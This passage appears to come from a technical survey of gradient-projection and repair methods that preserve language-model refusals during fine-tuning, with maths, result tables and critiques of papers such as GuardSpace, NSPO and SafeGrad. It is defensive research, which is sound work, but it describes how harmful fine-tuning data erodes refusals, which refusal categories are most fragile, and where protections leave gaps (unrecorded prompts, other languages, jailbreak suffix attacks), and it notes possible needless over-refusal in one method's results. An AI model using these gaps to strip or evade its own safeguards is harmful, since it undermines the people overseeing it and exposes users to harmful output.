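*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) applies this formula to networks that learn tasks in sequence and can't return to the old data. Its method, OGD, protects the network's outputs on old examples. A classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. Moving the weights at right angles to a logit's gradient leaves that logit unchanged to first order. After each task, OGD therefore stores the gradients of logits on some of that task's examples, and it makes later updates orthogonal to all of them.

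It would seem more natural to use gradients of the old loss, as GEM does. The chain rule shows the difficulty. For one example,

$$\nabla L = \nabla f\,(a - y),$$

where $\nabla f$ has one column for the gradient of each logit, $a$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, no entry of $a - y$ is larger than 0.001, so the loss gradient almost vanishes. A network that has just finished learning a task fits most of its examples this well. Its loss gradients are then poor guides to which weight changes would spoil its answers, whereas the logit gradients are still informative.

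Safety-trained models have the same problem. A model that already refuses reliably has a small refusal gradient, and the KL loss has zero gradient when fine-tuning begins. Logit gradients would provide directions to protect from the first step. If a weight change $\Delta$ is orthogonal to the gradient of every logit on the safety prompts, the earlier approximation of the KL loss, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, is zero.

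Farajtabar and colleagues build the basis with the Gram–Schmidt procedure that OGPSA also uses. An old task with $n$ examples and $c$ classes would give $nc$ directions. To save memory, they store only the gradient of the correct class's logit, for 200 examples per task. They also prove that a small enough plain gradient descent step with the projected gradient doesn't raise the new task's loss, since $\langle \tilde g, g\rangle = \|\tilde g\|^2$, which is never negative.

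In one test, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits over five tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The table shows accuracy after the fifth task.

| Method | First task | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| OGD | 79.5 | 88.4 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 89.4 |
| Training on all tasks together | 93.2 | 91.1 |

OGD prevented much of the forgetting, but its 200 directions per task did no better than A-GEM's single averaged direction. This is probably because A-GEM stores examples and recomputes their gradient at the current weights, while OGD keeps using gradients from the end of each task. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where a network's output gradients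 stay the same throughout training. In real networks, these gradients can change, so the stored ones may go out of date.

OGD needs too much memory for fine-tuning all the weights of a large model, because each stored direction has one entry for every weight. The digit network had about 90,000 weights, so 200 directions took 18 million numbers. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, one direction takes 16 gigabytes and 200 take 3.2 terabytes. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing these gradients "prohibitive" in deep learning. LoRA makes storing them feasible, since 200 directions fit in 4 gigabytes when there are ten million trainable parameters.

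Language models also have far more outputs to protect. They produce a logit for every token (a word or part of one) in their vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token refusal has more than 2.5 million logits. Protecting only the logit of the token that appears at each position reduces the number to 20.

### Gradient projection memory

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced GPM, which stores the directions to protect in the space of each layer's inputs instead of the space of all weights. This is much more compact. In a test on shuffled digits, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD.

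The method relies on a property of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights. Such a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $z = Wx$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $z_i$, and it does so by multiplying $x_j$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $\delta_i x_j$. For the whole matrix,

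$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top.$$

For a single example, every row of this gradient is a multiple of the layer's input. A batch's gradient is the sum of its examples' gradients, so each row is a linear combination of the batch's inputs. So whatever the loss, the rows of any gradient an old task could produce in this layer lie in the span of that task's inputs to the layer.

If the rows of an update $\Delta W$ are orthogonal to an old input $x$, then $\Delta W x = 0$, and the layer's output on that input stays exactly the same:

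$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx.$$

This holds for updates of any size, whereas OGD's protection is only first-order. If this property holds in every layer and nothing else in the network changes, the network's output on an old example stays the same.

In practice, old inputs usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so protecting them perfectly would leave nothing to train. GPM protects only the main directions, which it finds by singular value decomposition. Saha and colleagues put a sample of old inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$ and write it as $R = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are orthonormal directions in the input space. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values and written $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how far the inputs extend along each direction. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of all the inputs,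 which serves as a measure of their energy. GPM keeps the smallest number $k$ of directions for which

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \ \ge\ \epsilon\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold such as 0.95. With those directions as the columns of $M$, it replaces each new gradient $G$ with $G - GMM^\top$.

Suppose a layer takes in three numbers and produces one, and the old task gave it the inputs (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). The decomposition gives the directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, with singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5. Their squares are 9, 1 and 0.25, so the first direction accounts for 87.8% of the energy and the first two account for 97.6%. A new task has the input (2, 0, 1) and $\delta = 1$, so its gradient is (2, 0, 1). The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

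| Threshold | Directions protected | Projected gradient | Change in the three old outputs | Task progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | (2, 0, 1) | −0.4, −0.2, −0.05 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 1 | (1, −1, 1) | −0.1, +0.1, −0.05 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, −0.05 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0% |

The third old input is short, so it gets no protection until the threshold is so high that it leaves no room for learning. Energy measures the size of inputs, not their importance. A threshold of 0.95 would leave the third direction open to change even if that direction distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones.

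When GPM finishes another task, it removes from the new inputs whatever $M$ already covers, decomposes the rest and adds more columns to $M$, so the protected subspace can only grow. After five unrelated image datasets, GPM had blocked further learning in 78% of the gradient space. But it still performed well over ten shuffled-digit tasks, with an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 83.6% for A-GEM and 82.6% for OGD. Training took 245 seconds, compared with 1,658 for OGD.

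A provider that wants to preserve refusals has only one old task to protect, but varied harmful prompts could still fill much of a layer's input space. Kim, Won and colleagues measured the singular values of Llama-2-7B-Chat's layer inputs on safety examples and found that they fall steeply, so a few directions hold most of the energy. This is limited evidence that safety itself takes up few directions, because the calculation doesn't first subtract the average input. The largest direction therefore probably reflects what the inputs have in common, much of which they may share with ordinary text.

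### Safety-preserving fine-tuning

Zhang, Hu and colleagues proposed safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) in January 2026. It extends conflict-based projection from a single safety gradient to a subspace, removing the components of the task gradient that conflict with that subspace. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, whose dominant direction can be estimated from a single example, while task gradients spread over many more dimensions. If so, removing the conflicting components should usually have little effect on task performance.

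Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that training with SPF converges on the task and that the drift in safety stays within a bound. Some safety and task performance can still be lost under these guarantees. In general, training with projection converges when the projected gradient reaches zero. If the remaining task gradient lies inside the protected subspace, this can happen while the task loss is still above its minimum.

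A simple calculation shows what can contribute to drift in any method of this kind. Let $r$ be the part of the safety gradient that the protected subspace misses, and let $L$ be an upper limit on the curvature of the safety loss. A plain step along a projected gradient $\tilde g$ then raises the safety loss by at most

$$\eta\,\|r\|\,\|\tilde g\| + \tfrac12 L\,\eta^2\|\tilde g\|^2.$$

Taking more, smaller steps reduces the total contribution of the second term but not the first. A bound on drift is therefore reassuring only if the subspace captures nearly all of the safety gradient or training is short.

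Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that SPF recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data is adversarial, and maintains task performance. Kim, Won and colleagues discuss SPF and SafeGrad but include neither in their main comparison, so that comparison doesn't independently test these results.

### GuardSpace

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, apply the input-based idea to refusals. Their method, GuardSpace, aims to keep each layer's output on harmful prompts exactly as it was. Before fine-tuning, they run harmful prompts through the safety-trained model and record the inputs $X$ to each linear layer. They then compute $C = XX^\top$ and find its eigenvectors, which are the same directions that the singular value decomposition of $X$ would give. The eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero are directions in which no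 harmful input extends. GuardSpace builds from them a projector $P$, for which $PX = 0$, and puts it inside the LoRA adapter, so that the layer computes

$$(W' + BAP)\,x.$$

Whatever values $B$ and $A$ take, the adapter contributes nothing on the recorded inputs. $P$ stays fixed throughout fine-tuning.

In gradient projection, AdamW's rescaling of the updates to $A$ and $B$ can break the constraint, and so can the product of their changes. Putting the projector inside the model prevents both. GuardSpace also doesn't need example refusals to imitate or a safety gradient at each step.

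A second component of GuardSpace splits $W$ into parts according to how much each contributes to the layer's response to harmful prompts. It freezes the parts that contribute most and initializes the adapters from the 128 that contribute least. The frozen matrix $W'$ is $W$ minus the adapters' initial contribution, so adding the adapters doesn't initially change the model's outputs.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics mixed with different shares of harmful data. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests and solved 13.8% of the mathematics problems.

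| Harmful ratio | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, plain LoRA | 8.8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| Unsafe answers, GuardSpace | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy, plain LoRA | 24.6 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| Accuracy, GuardSpace | 26.0 | 28.6 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 24.4 |

Plain LoRA's drop to 34.0% at a ratio of 15% suggests that single runs vary a good deal, but GuardSpace's advantage is much larger than that variation. At a ratio of 10%, averaged over this task and two text-classification tasks, 2.4% of answers were unsafe with GuardSpace and 8.1% with the best rival, AsFT. The method in *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises movement away from a direction found by comparing weights with and without safety training.

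The projector may explain why GuardSpace's results hardly depend on the harmful ratio. When a harmful training example produces inputs like the recorded ones, $Px$ is close to zero, so the adapter receives almost no gradient from them and learns little. SafeGrad's projection, by contrast, preserves almost all of the first-order progress on the harmful task. However, GuardSpace records only prompts, so an adapter might still learn something from the words of a harmful answer.

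Unlike Yi and colleagues, the GuardSpace researchers tested projection separately from the rest of the method. With neither the projector nor the special initialisation, 56.0% of answers were unsafe. The special initialisation alone reduced this to 52.0%, the projector with ordinary LoRA initialisation reduced it to 5.2%, and both together reduced it to 3.6%, so the projector accounts for almost all of the protection. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test of about 250 requests. If so, the gap between 5.2% and 3.6% is only four answers.

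In practice, the protection is probably not exact. Most of Llama-2-7B's layers take inputs with 4,096 entries, and the researchers built the projector from 520 prompts. If these averaged even ten tokens, they would supply 5,200 input vectors, which would probably extend at least slightly in every direction and leave no eigenvalue at exactly zero. An implementation would then have to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate. Unseen harmful prompts are protected only as far as they resemble the recorded ones. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% with more than 220.

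GuardSpace also did well on other models, but its advantage over replay was less consistent. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, it cut unsafe answers from 30.0% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 65.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, it left 2.8% unsafe answers and reached 70.2% accuracy. Replay, which simply mixes in safety examples, also left 2.8% but reached 76.2% accuracy. Both accuracies were below the 77.2% that Gemma scored before fine-tuning, so the model didn't need to learn this task.

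### NSPO

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* describes NSPO, a method for protecting general abilities during safety training. NSPO builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Ordinary GRPO adds a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. NSPO drops the penalty and projects each weight matrix's gradient away from the layer inputs that general tasks produce.

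To collect those inputs, the researchers run 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model once, before training starts. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers protect every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.0005. The projector then stays fixed. In the table, the first three benchmarks give the percentage of harmful answers, so lower is better, and higher is better for the rest.

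| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
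| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The largest loss was about three points, on instruction following with Llama. A rival method, W-DOOR, matched NSPO on HarmBench with Qwen and beat it on SORRY-Bench, but cut the model's score on school mathematics from 81.7% to 57.9%. None of the seven general benchmarks is designed to detect needless refusals, so some of the safety gain could have come from excessive caution.

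In comparisons with NSPO, GRPO without the KL penalty made models safe but damaged their general abilities, while adding the penalty preserved those abilities but left the models much less safe. NSPO largely avoided both problems. It was also faster than GRPO with the penalty because it doesn't compute a reference model's probabilities. On Llama, a step took 84.8 seconds with NSPO, compared with 108.5 for GRPO with the penalty and 81.2 without it.

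Further tests of NSPO showed that, as with GPM, protecting more directions leaves less room for learning. Increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 improved general abilities but made safety worse. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold, which protects more directions, did the same. The two settings interact because the matrix that NSPO decomposes is, as defined, a sum over tokens. Its eigenvalues grow with the sample, so more of them pass a fixed threshold. GPM's threshold is a share of the total energy, so it doesn't have this problem.

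The NSPO paper's proof that outputs on general tasks stay the same covers only plain gradient steps. NSPO projects the gradient but, unlike GuardSpace, has no projector inside the model, so an optimiser that rescales each weight separately could turn the update back towards the protected inputs.

### Whether to project only when there is conflict

SPF projects only where the gradients conflict, while OGD, GPM, GuardSpace, NSPO and OGPSA remove everything in the protected subspace. In the example with weapons and fraud requests, removing the whole subspace turns (−2, 2, 1) into (0, 0, 1), which keeps 11% of the task progress. A rule that removed only the conflict with weapons refusals would give (0, 2, 1), which would keep 56% and make the model more likely to refuse fraud requests.

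A conditional rule depends on which direction along a line is harmful, and a subspace doesn't specify this. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) span the same line, and a singular value decomposition may return either. Even with the correct signs, testing each basis vector separately can miss a conflict. Suppose two safety gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Gram–Schmidt turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). A task gradient of (1, 0.5) has a positive inner product with both basis vectors, but its inner product with the second safety gradient is −0.2. GEM avoids this problem by keeping the original gradients as separate constraints.

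A conditional rule would make little sense for methods that preserve outputs. A layer's output on a harmful prompt has no better or worse direction in which to move, so GuardSpace and GPM aim to keep it unchanged.

Unconditional projection avoids relying on the sign of a noisy inner product, which is often wrong when estimated from small batches. But it also blocks changes that would improve safety. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, training on school mathematics made Qwen-3-4B safer, and a rule that holds the model's behaviour on harmful prompts fixed would probably have blocked some of that gain.

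### Gradients or layer inputs

Protecting an input direction restricts fine-tuning far more than protecting a gradient. In a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, protecting one gradient removes one of the update's 16.8 million dimensions. Protecting one input direction removes 4,096, because the update to every row must be orthogonal to that direction. However, storing the input direction takes only 4,096 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the gradient.

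Input-based protection is also less selective. It preserves everything a layer does with inputs of a certain kind, whether or not that affects refusals. If a company fine-tuned a model on explanations of malware for network defence, the training inputs would probably resemble harmful prompts about malware. GuardSpace might then prevent the model from learning much of the task, even if learning it wouldn't weaken refusals. A gradient-based method would block only the part of the update that changes the safety loss. GuardSpace's published tasks are film reviews, news topics and school mathematics, which don't raise this problem.

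Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA, which protected at most two gradient directions at a time, with GPM, which protected input directions in each layer. The two methods preserved similar levels of broad knowledge and instruction following, though OGPSA did better on short factual questions and the model trained with GPM refused somewhat more of the harmful WildChat requests. This is some direct evidence that one or two regularly refreshed gradients can preserve about as much as a much larger fixed subspace.

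Kim, Won and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called WSR-Tune. They rewrite each weight matrix in new coordinates, chosen using layer inputs on safety examples, so that each column corresponds to one direction in the input space. They then freeze the 10% of entries that matter most for refusals, as measured by the size of the safety gradient. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, they tested it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones.

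| Method | Average success of harmful requests | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Freezing by safety gradient, original coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Freezing by safety gradient, input-based coordinates | 6.9 | 39.0 |

Using gradients to choose what to freeze gave most of the benefit. Changing the coordinates reduced the share of requests that succeeded by another 2.3 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. In the new coordinates, freezing 1% of the entries worked as well as freezing 10%, with 6.8% of requests succeeding.

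## How many safety examples the projection needs

The safety examples used in gradient projection have to give an accurate estimate of the safety gradient's direction and represent everything the model should refuse. A handful may be enough to estimate the direction but far too few to cover the full range of refusals.

Suppose each example's gradient is the average gradient of the whole collection plus an unrelated deviation of its own. If a single example typically has a cosine of $c$ with that average, the mean of $n$ examples has a cosine of about

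$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1/c^2 - 1)/n}}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, ten examples reach 0.88 and a hundred reach 0.99, so extra examples soon add little. Coverage of different kinds of request improves more slowly. If a kind makes up a share $p$ of the collection, $n$ random examples miss it completely with probability $(1-p)^n$. Ten examples have a 35% chance of missing a kind that makes up 10% of the collection, and a hundred have a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. Drawing more examples can't cover a harm that the collection lacks. How much these gaps matter depends on whether protecting one kind of refusal also protects others.

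### SafeGrad with 10 to 200 examples

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad with different numbers of safety examples, using film-review training data that was 10% harmful. Without a defence, 51.0% of answers were unsafe.

| Safety examples | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score with KL loss (%) | 4.60 | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Task accuracy with KL loss (%) | 93.81 | 94.04 | 93.92 | 93.58 | 93.69 |

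The test had 1,000 harmful prompts, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only 11 answers, which could easily be chance. With an ordinary supervised loss on written refusals, ten examples left 31.50% of answers unsafe, and the method needed at least 100 examples to come close to the KL results.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about how many examples are needed to estimate the safety gradient. If SafeGrad's safety batches hold ten examples, as its task batches do, each safety gradient is an average over ten examples whether the pool contains 10 or 200. A larger pool then adds variety but doesn't make any single gradient more precise.

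Yi and colleagues attribute the KL loss's advantage to the extra information in each example, since the loss sets a target for every next token. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" 70% of the time, "Sorry" 29% and "Sure" 1%, and fine-tuning changes these to 70%, 20% and 10%. If the written refusal begins with "I", the loss on that refusal's first token hasn't changed, although the model has become ten times as likely to start complying. The table shows the gradient with respect to each token's logit. Training lowers a logit if its gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative.

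| First token | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| KL loss | 0 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

The supervised loss pushes "Sorry" down harder than "Sure", though "Sorry" begins a perfectly good refusal. The KL loss corrects exactly what fine-tuning changed.

Memorisation may also contribute. With ten examples in batches of ten, the model trains on each one 1,000 times. It can learn to reproduce those ten refusals but stop refusing anything else, and the supervised loss would hardly change. Ten full sets of probabilities are harder to memorise.

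A separate experiment also supports using the KL loss when safety data is scarce. *Selective Generalization*, a post on a researchers' forum, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with a limited set of examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data did not improve the model's general behaviour. Giving them more weight did, but it reduced performance on the task. A KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs of the methods tested.

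### Repairing a model with one example

*Safety at One Shot*, which Zhang, He and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a single safety example to repair a model after fine-tuning has damaged it. The researchers train the damaged model for ten epochs on a question about how to bypass system security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning and after the repair.

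| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100 → 17.0 | 100 → 10.6 |
| 100 harmful examples plus a harmful answer to the repair question | 95.8 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 100 → 10.3 |
| Chat summaries (harmless) | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |

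The repair barely changed summarisation scores, which stayed the same for Llama and Mistral and fell from 73.9 to 73.6 for Qwen. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten for GPT-4.1. These cut the model's rate of harmful answers from 96.4% to zero.

Choosing the single example used for the repair takes more data than the repair itself. Zhang, He and colleagues started with 256 refusals and searched for the one that would bring the model closest to the original on harmful prompts while keeping it close to the fine-tuned model on task prompts. The result doesn't depend on that one refusal, because they also repaired models with examples selected from three other safety collections and with refusals written by four different models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, repairs with these alternatives left Llama-3.1 with at most 0.9% harmful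 answers, Mistral with 14.1% to 19.6%, and Qwen with 9.8% to 11.7%.

Adding more safety examples made the repaired models noticeably worse at the task and hardly any safer, so Zhang, He and colleagues recommend using only one example. But ten epochs on a larger set can also mean more weight updates, so the extra training, rather than the extra examples, may have worsened task performance.

### The evidence that safety gradients are low rank

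To explain why one example is enough, Zhang, He and colleagues decomposed the safety gradient of each weight matrix into singular directions and measured how much of the gradient's energy lies in the directions with the largest singular values.

| Directions kept | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
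| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Any gradient from a short text has low rank compared with the thousands of dimensions in these matrices. In a linear layer, each token contributes one term of the form $\delta x^\top$, so a gradient from 40 tokens can't have a rank above 40, whatever the text is about. The concentration may therefore not be specific to safety examples. A fair test would compare refusals with task examples of the same length, but the published figures cover only safety gradients.

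The researchers also compared the gradient from one example with the average gradient over the safety set. Let the columns of $U$ and $\bar U$ be the left singular vectors of the two gradients, which are directions in the layer's output space. The overlap is

$$\phi = \frac{\|U^\top \bar U\|_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank} U,\ \operatorname{rank} \bar U)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when one subspace contains the other and 0 when they are at right angles. For three generally worded refusals, the overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 on the Llama models and from 0.89 to 0.94 on Mistral and Qwen. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by only about 0.005.

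This measure is weaker than a cosine, because it ignores the right singular vectors, the sizes of the singular values and the sign. Consider the gradients

$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ both have the left singular vector (1, 0), so their overlap is 1. Yet their inner product is zero, so projecting an update against $G_1$ would do nothing to protect $G_2$. The overlap shows that different refusals change a layer's output in similar directions, but not that one refusal's gradient can replace the batch gradient in a projection rule.

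Zhang, He and colleagues also prove that if the curvature of the loss has an effective rank (the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest) of at most $r$, the number of repair steps grows with $r$ and not with the number of weights. The proof also assumes that the gradient stays large whenever the loss is far from its minimum. In line with this result, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs. But the theorem concerns the loss on the example used for training, so it can't explain why the model starts refusing other requests too.

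### Why repair can need fewer examples than protection

A repair moves the weights along the safety gradient until the model refuses harmful requests again. Projection during fine-tuning blocks only movement against that gradient.

Suppose a model refuses weapons requests when $s + w$ is positive and fraud requests when $s + f$ is positive, where $s$ is a weight that both kinds of refusal share. It starts with $s = 1$ and $w = f = 0$. Fine-tuning lowers $w$ and $f$ to −2, so both sums become −1 and the model answers both kinds of request. Training on one weapons refusal then raises both $s$ and $w$. When each has risen by 1.5, the sums are 2 and 0.5, and the model refuses both kinds again. If a developer instead uses that weapons refusal for projection, a task that lowers only $f$ doesn't conflict with it, so the model can start answering fraud requests without triggering the projection.

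The number of examples needed also depends on the state of the model. When the model is safe, its refusal gradient is small and may largely reflect how refusals are worded. If its safety training has been damaged, the gradient is large and mostly reflects whether the model refuses at all.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also make the single-example claim for protection, because safety-preserving fine-tuning relies on a safety direction estimated from one sample. This claim is stronger than the one about repair, and the repair experiments don't establish it. SafeGrad's success with ten examples doesn't settle the question either, because SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to each update. In the example above, that addition would keep raising the shared weight $s$, much as a repair does.

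Methods that protect layer inputs seem to need more examples, since GuardSpace protected poorly even with 120 harmful prompts.

### Reference examples for general abilities

Sun and colleagues studied how many examples the reverse case needs, using OGPSA, which protects general abilities during safety training. They varied the number of reference examples for each of two abilities, helpfulness and truthfulness, and compared the results with replay of 10,000 general examples. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, where higher is better.

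| Training | Resisting disguised requests | Short factual questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 |
| DPO alone | 63.60 | 1.57 | 63.22 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples | 46.89 | 3.29 | 62.85 |
| OGPSA, 50 per ability | 70.69 | 3.37 | 61.18 |
| OGPSA, 100 per ability | 71.29 | 3.37 | 64.33 |
| OGPSA, 150 per ability | 72.48 | 3.24 | 61.92 |
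| OGPSA, 200 per ability | 72.64 | 3.35 | 63.40 |

Fifty examples per ability restored factual accuracy as well as 200 did. The instruction-following scores went up and down without a trend. That test has about 540 prompts, and the highest and lowest scores differ by 17 answers. After supervised fine-tuning, 50 examples again did nearly as well as 200.

The comparison with replay provides little evidence about sample size. The general examples made up half of the replay model's training data and diluted its safety training, which is probably why its resistance to disguised requests barely improved. OGPSA uses its reference examples only to determine which part of each update to remove.

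Sun and colleagues also tested whether each ability needs its own direction. With DPO, two separate directions gave 63.40% on instruction following and 90.68% on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. One direction averaged over both sets gave 61.00% and 89.21%. A single direction for helpfulness left factual accuracy at 1.94%. Sun and colleagues describe their supervised fine-tuning results as consistent with this, but in those results the averaged direction did slightly better on the first two tests (63.40% against 63.03%, and 88.74% against 87.07%). Ma and colleagues' comparison of separate and pooled constraints is stronger evidence for separate directions.

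### Harms that the examples leave out

In Yi and colleagues' experiments, the harmful training data and the safety examples both came from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and the test prompts came from BeaverTails itself. SafeGrad therefore defended against the same kinds of harm that its examples showed. Its protection probably transferred between some harms, since BeaverTails has 14 categories and ten examples are unlikely to represent them all. But the prompts share a style and a source, and in real use a provider can't count on harmful data matching its safety examples in either respect.

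The repair experiments give more direct evidence of transfer. Zhang, He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and it then answered 95.2% of harmful requests. They repaired it with one refusal on a single subject and tested it on requests from 11 categories.

| Subject of the refusal | Harmful requests answered after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| General (three examples) | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3 |
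| Illegal activity | 0.6 |
| Privacy violation | 1.2 |
| Fraud | 3.0 |
| Physical harm | 3.3 |
| Child abuse | 3.3 |
| Political campaigning | 5.8 |
| Adult content | 8.2 |
| Hate and violence | 12.4 |
| Economic harm | 12.4 |
| Personal financial advice | 15.2 |
| Malware | 16.4 |

Even the worst choice removed most of the damage, so a refusal on one subject clearly affects others. The remaining gaps could still be serious. On this test of 330 requests, 16.4% is 54 answers, nearly as many as two categories contain, and the overall percentage doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in a subject that the repair missed. The experiment also used only one refusal per subject, so differences in wording may explain part of the ranking.

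Fine-tuning damages some refusals more than others, which makes the choice of safety examples more important. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 examples it ranked as most damaging to safety. The model became much more willing to produce adult content, political campaign material, disinformation and phishing messages, but showed no significant change on physical harm or illegal activities. Safety examples about bombs and burglary might therefore show little conflict with the fine-tuning data while other refusals weakened. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern among individual safety examples. Models consistently forgot some more readily than others, regardless of the amount of harmful data, so a small random sample could easily contain none of the fragile ones.

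A developer could choose examples that cover the fragile refusals, but good safety data is hard to get. Farn, Su and colleagues point out in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that added safety data is usually worse than the data used in the original safety training, which outsiders generally can't obtain. The KL loss partly avoids this problem because it takes its targets from the safety-trained model. But the developer still has to supply the prompts, and the loss will preserve that model's mistakes along with its refusals.

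New harms may also emerge after a developer has chosen the examples. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (2025) proposes a method that extends its protection to new safety concerns as they appear. The method projects the weights of selected neurons onto safety directions after fine-tuning, so it doesn't require more training.

### Other languages and jailbreaks

The safety tests used by Yi, by Zhang and He, and by Sun and their colleagues were in English, so they don't show whether a few English refusals protect refusals in Swahili or Korean. Translating the safety prompts would be an easy way to cover more languages, especially with the KL loss, because the original model can supply the answers. This would preserve only the safety that the model already had in each language.

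There is also little evidence on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Tests of the one-example repair used only direct requests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that safety-preserving fine-tuning resists "dynamic jailbreak attacks", which would be the most relevant result for projection during training.

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA against I-GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a request so that the model complies. The attack succeeded against the original Qwen model 82% of the time. Supervised safety training cut this to 32% on its own and 26% with OGPSA, while DPO cut it to 54% on its own and 24% with OGPSA. So protecting general abilities with a few hundred examples did not obviously make the model more vulnerable, at least to this attack. The experiment doesn't show whether a few safety examples can preserve resistance to jailbreaks during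 later fine-tuning.

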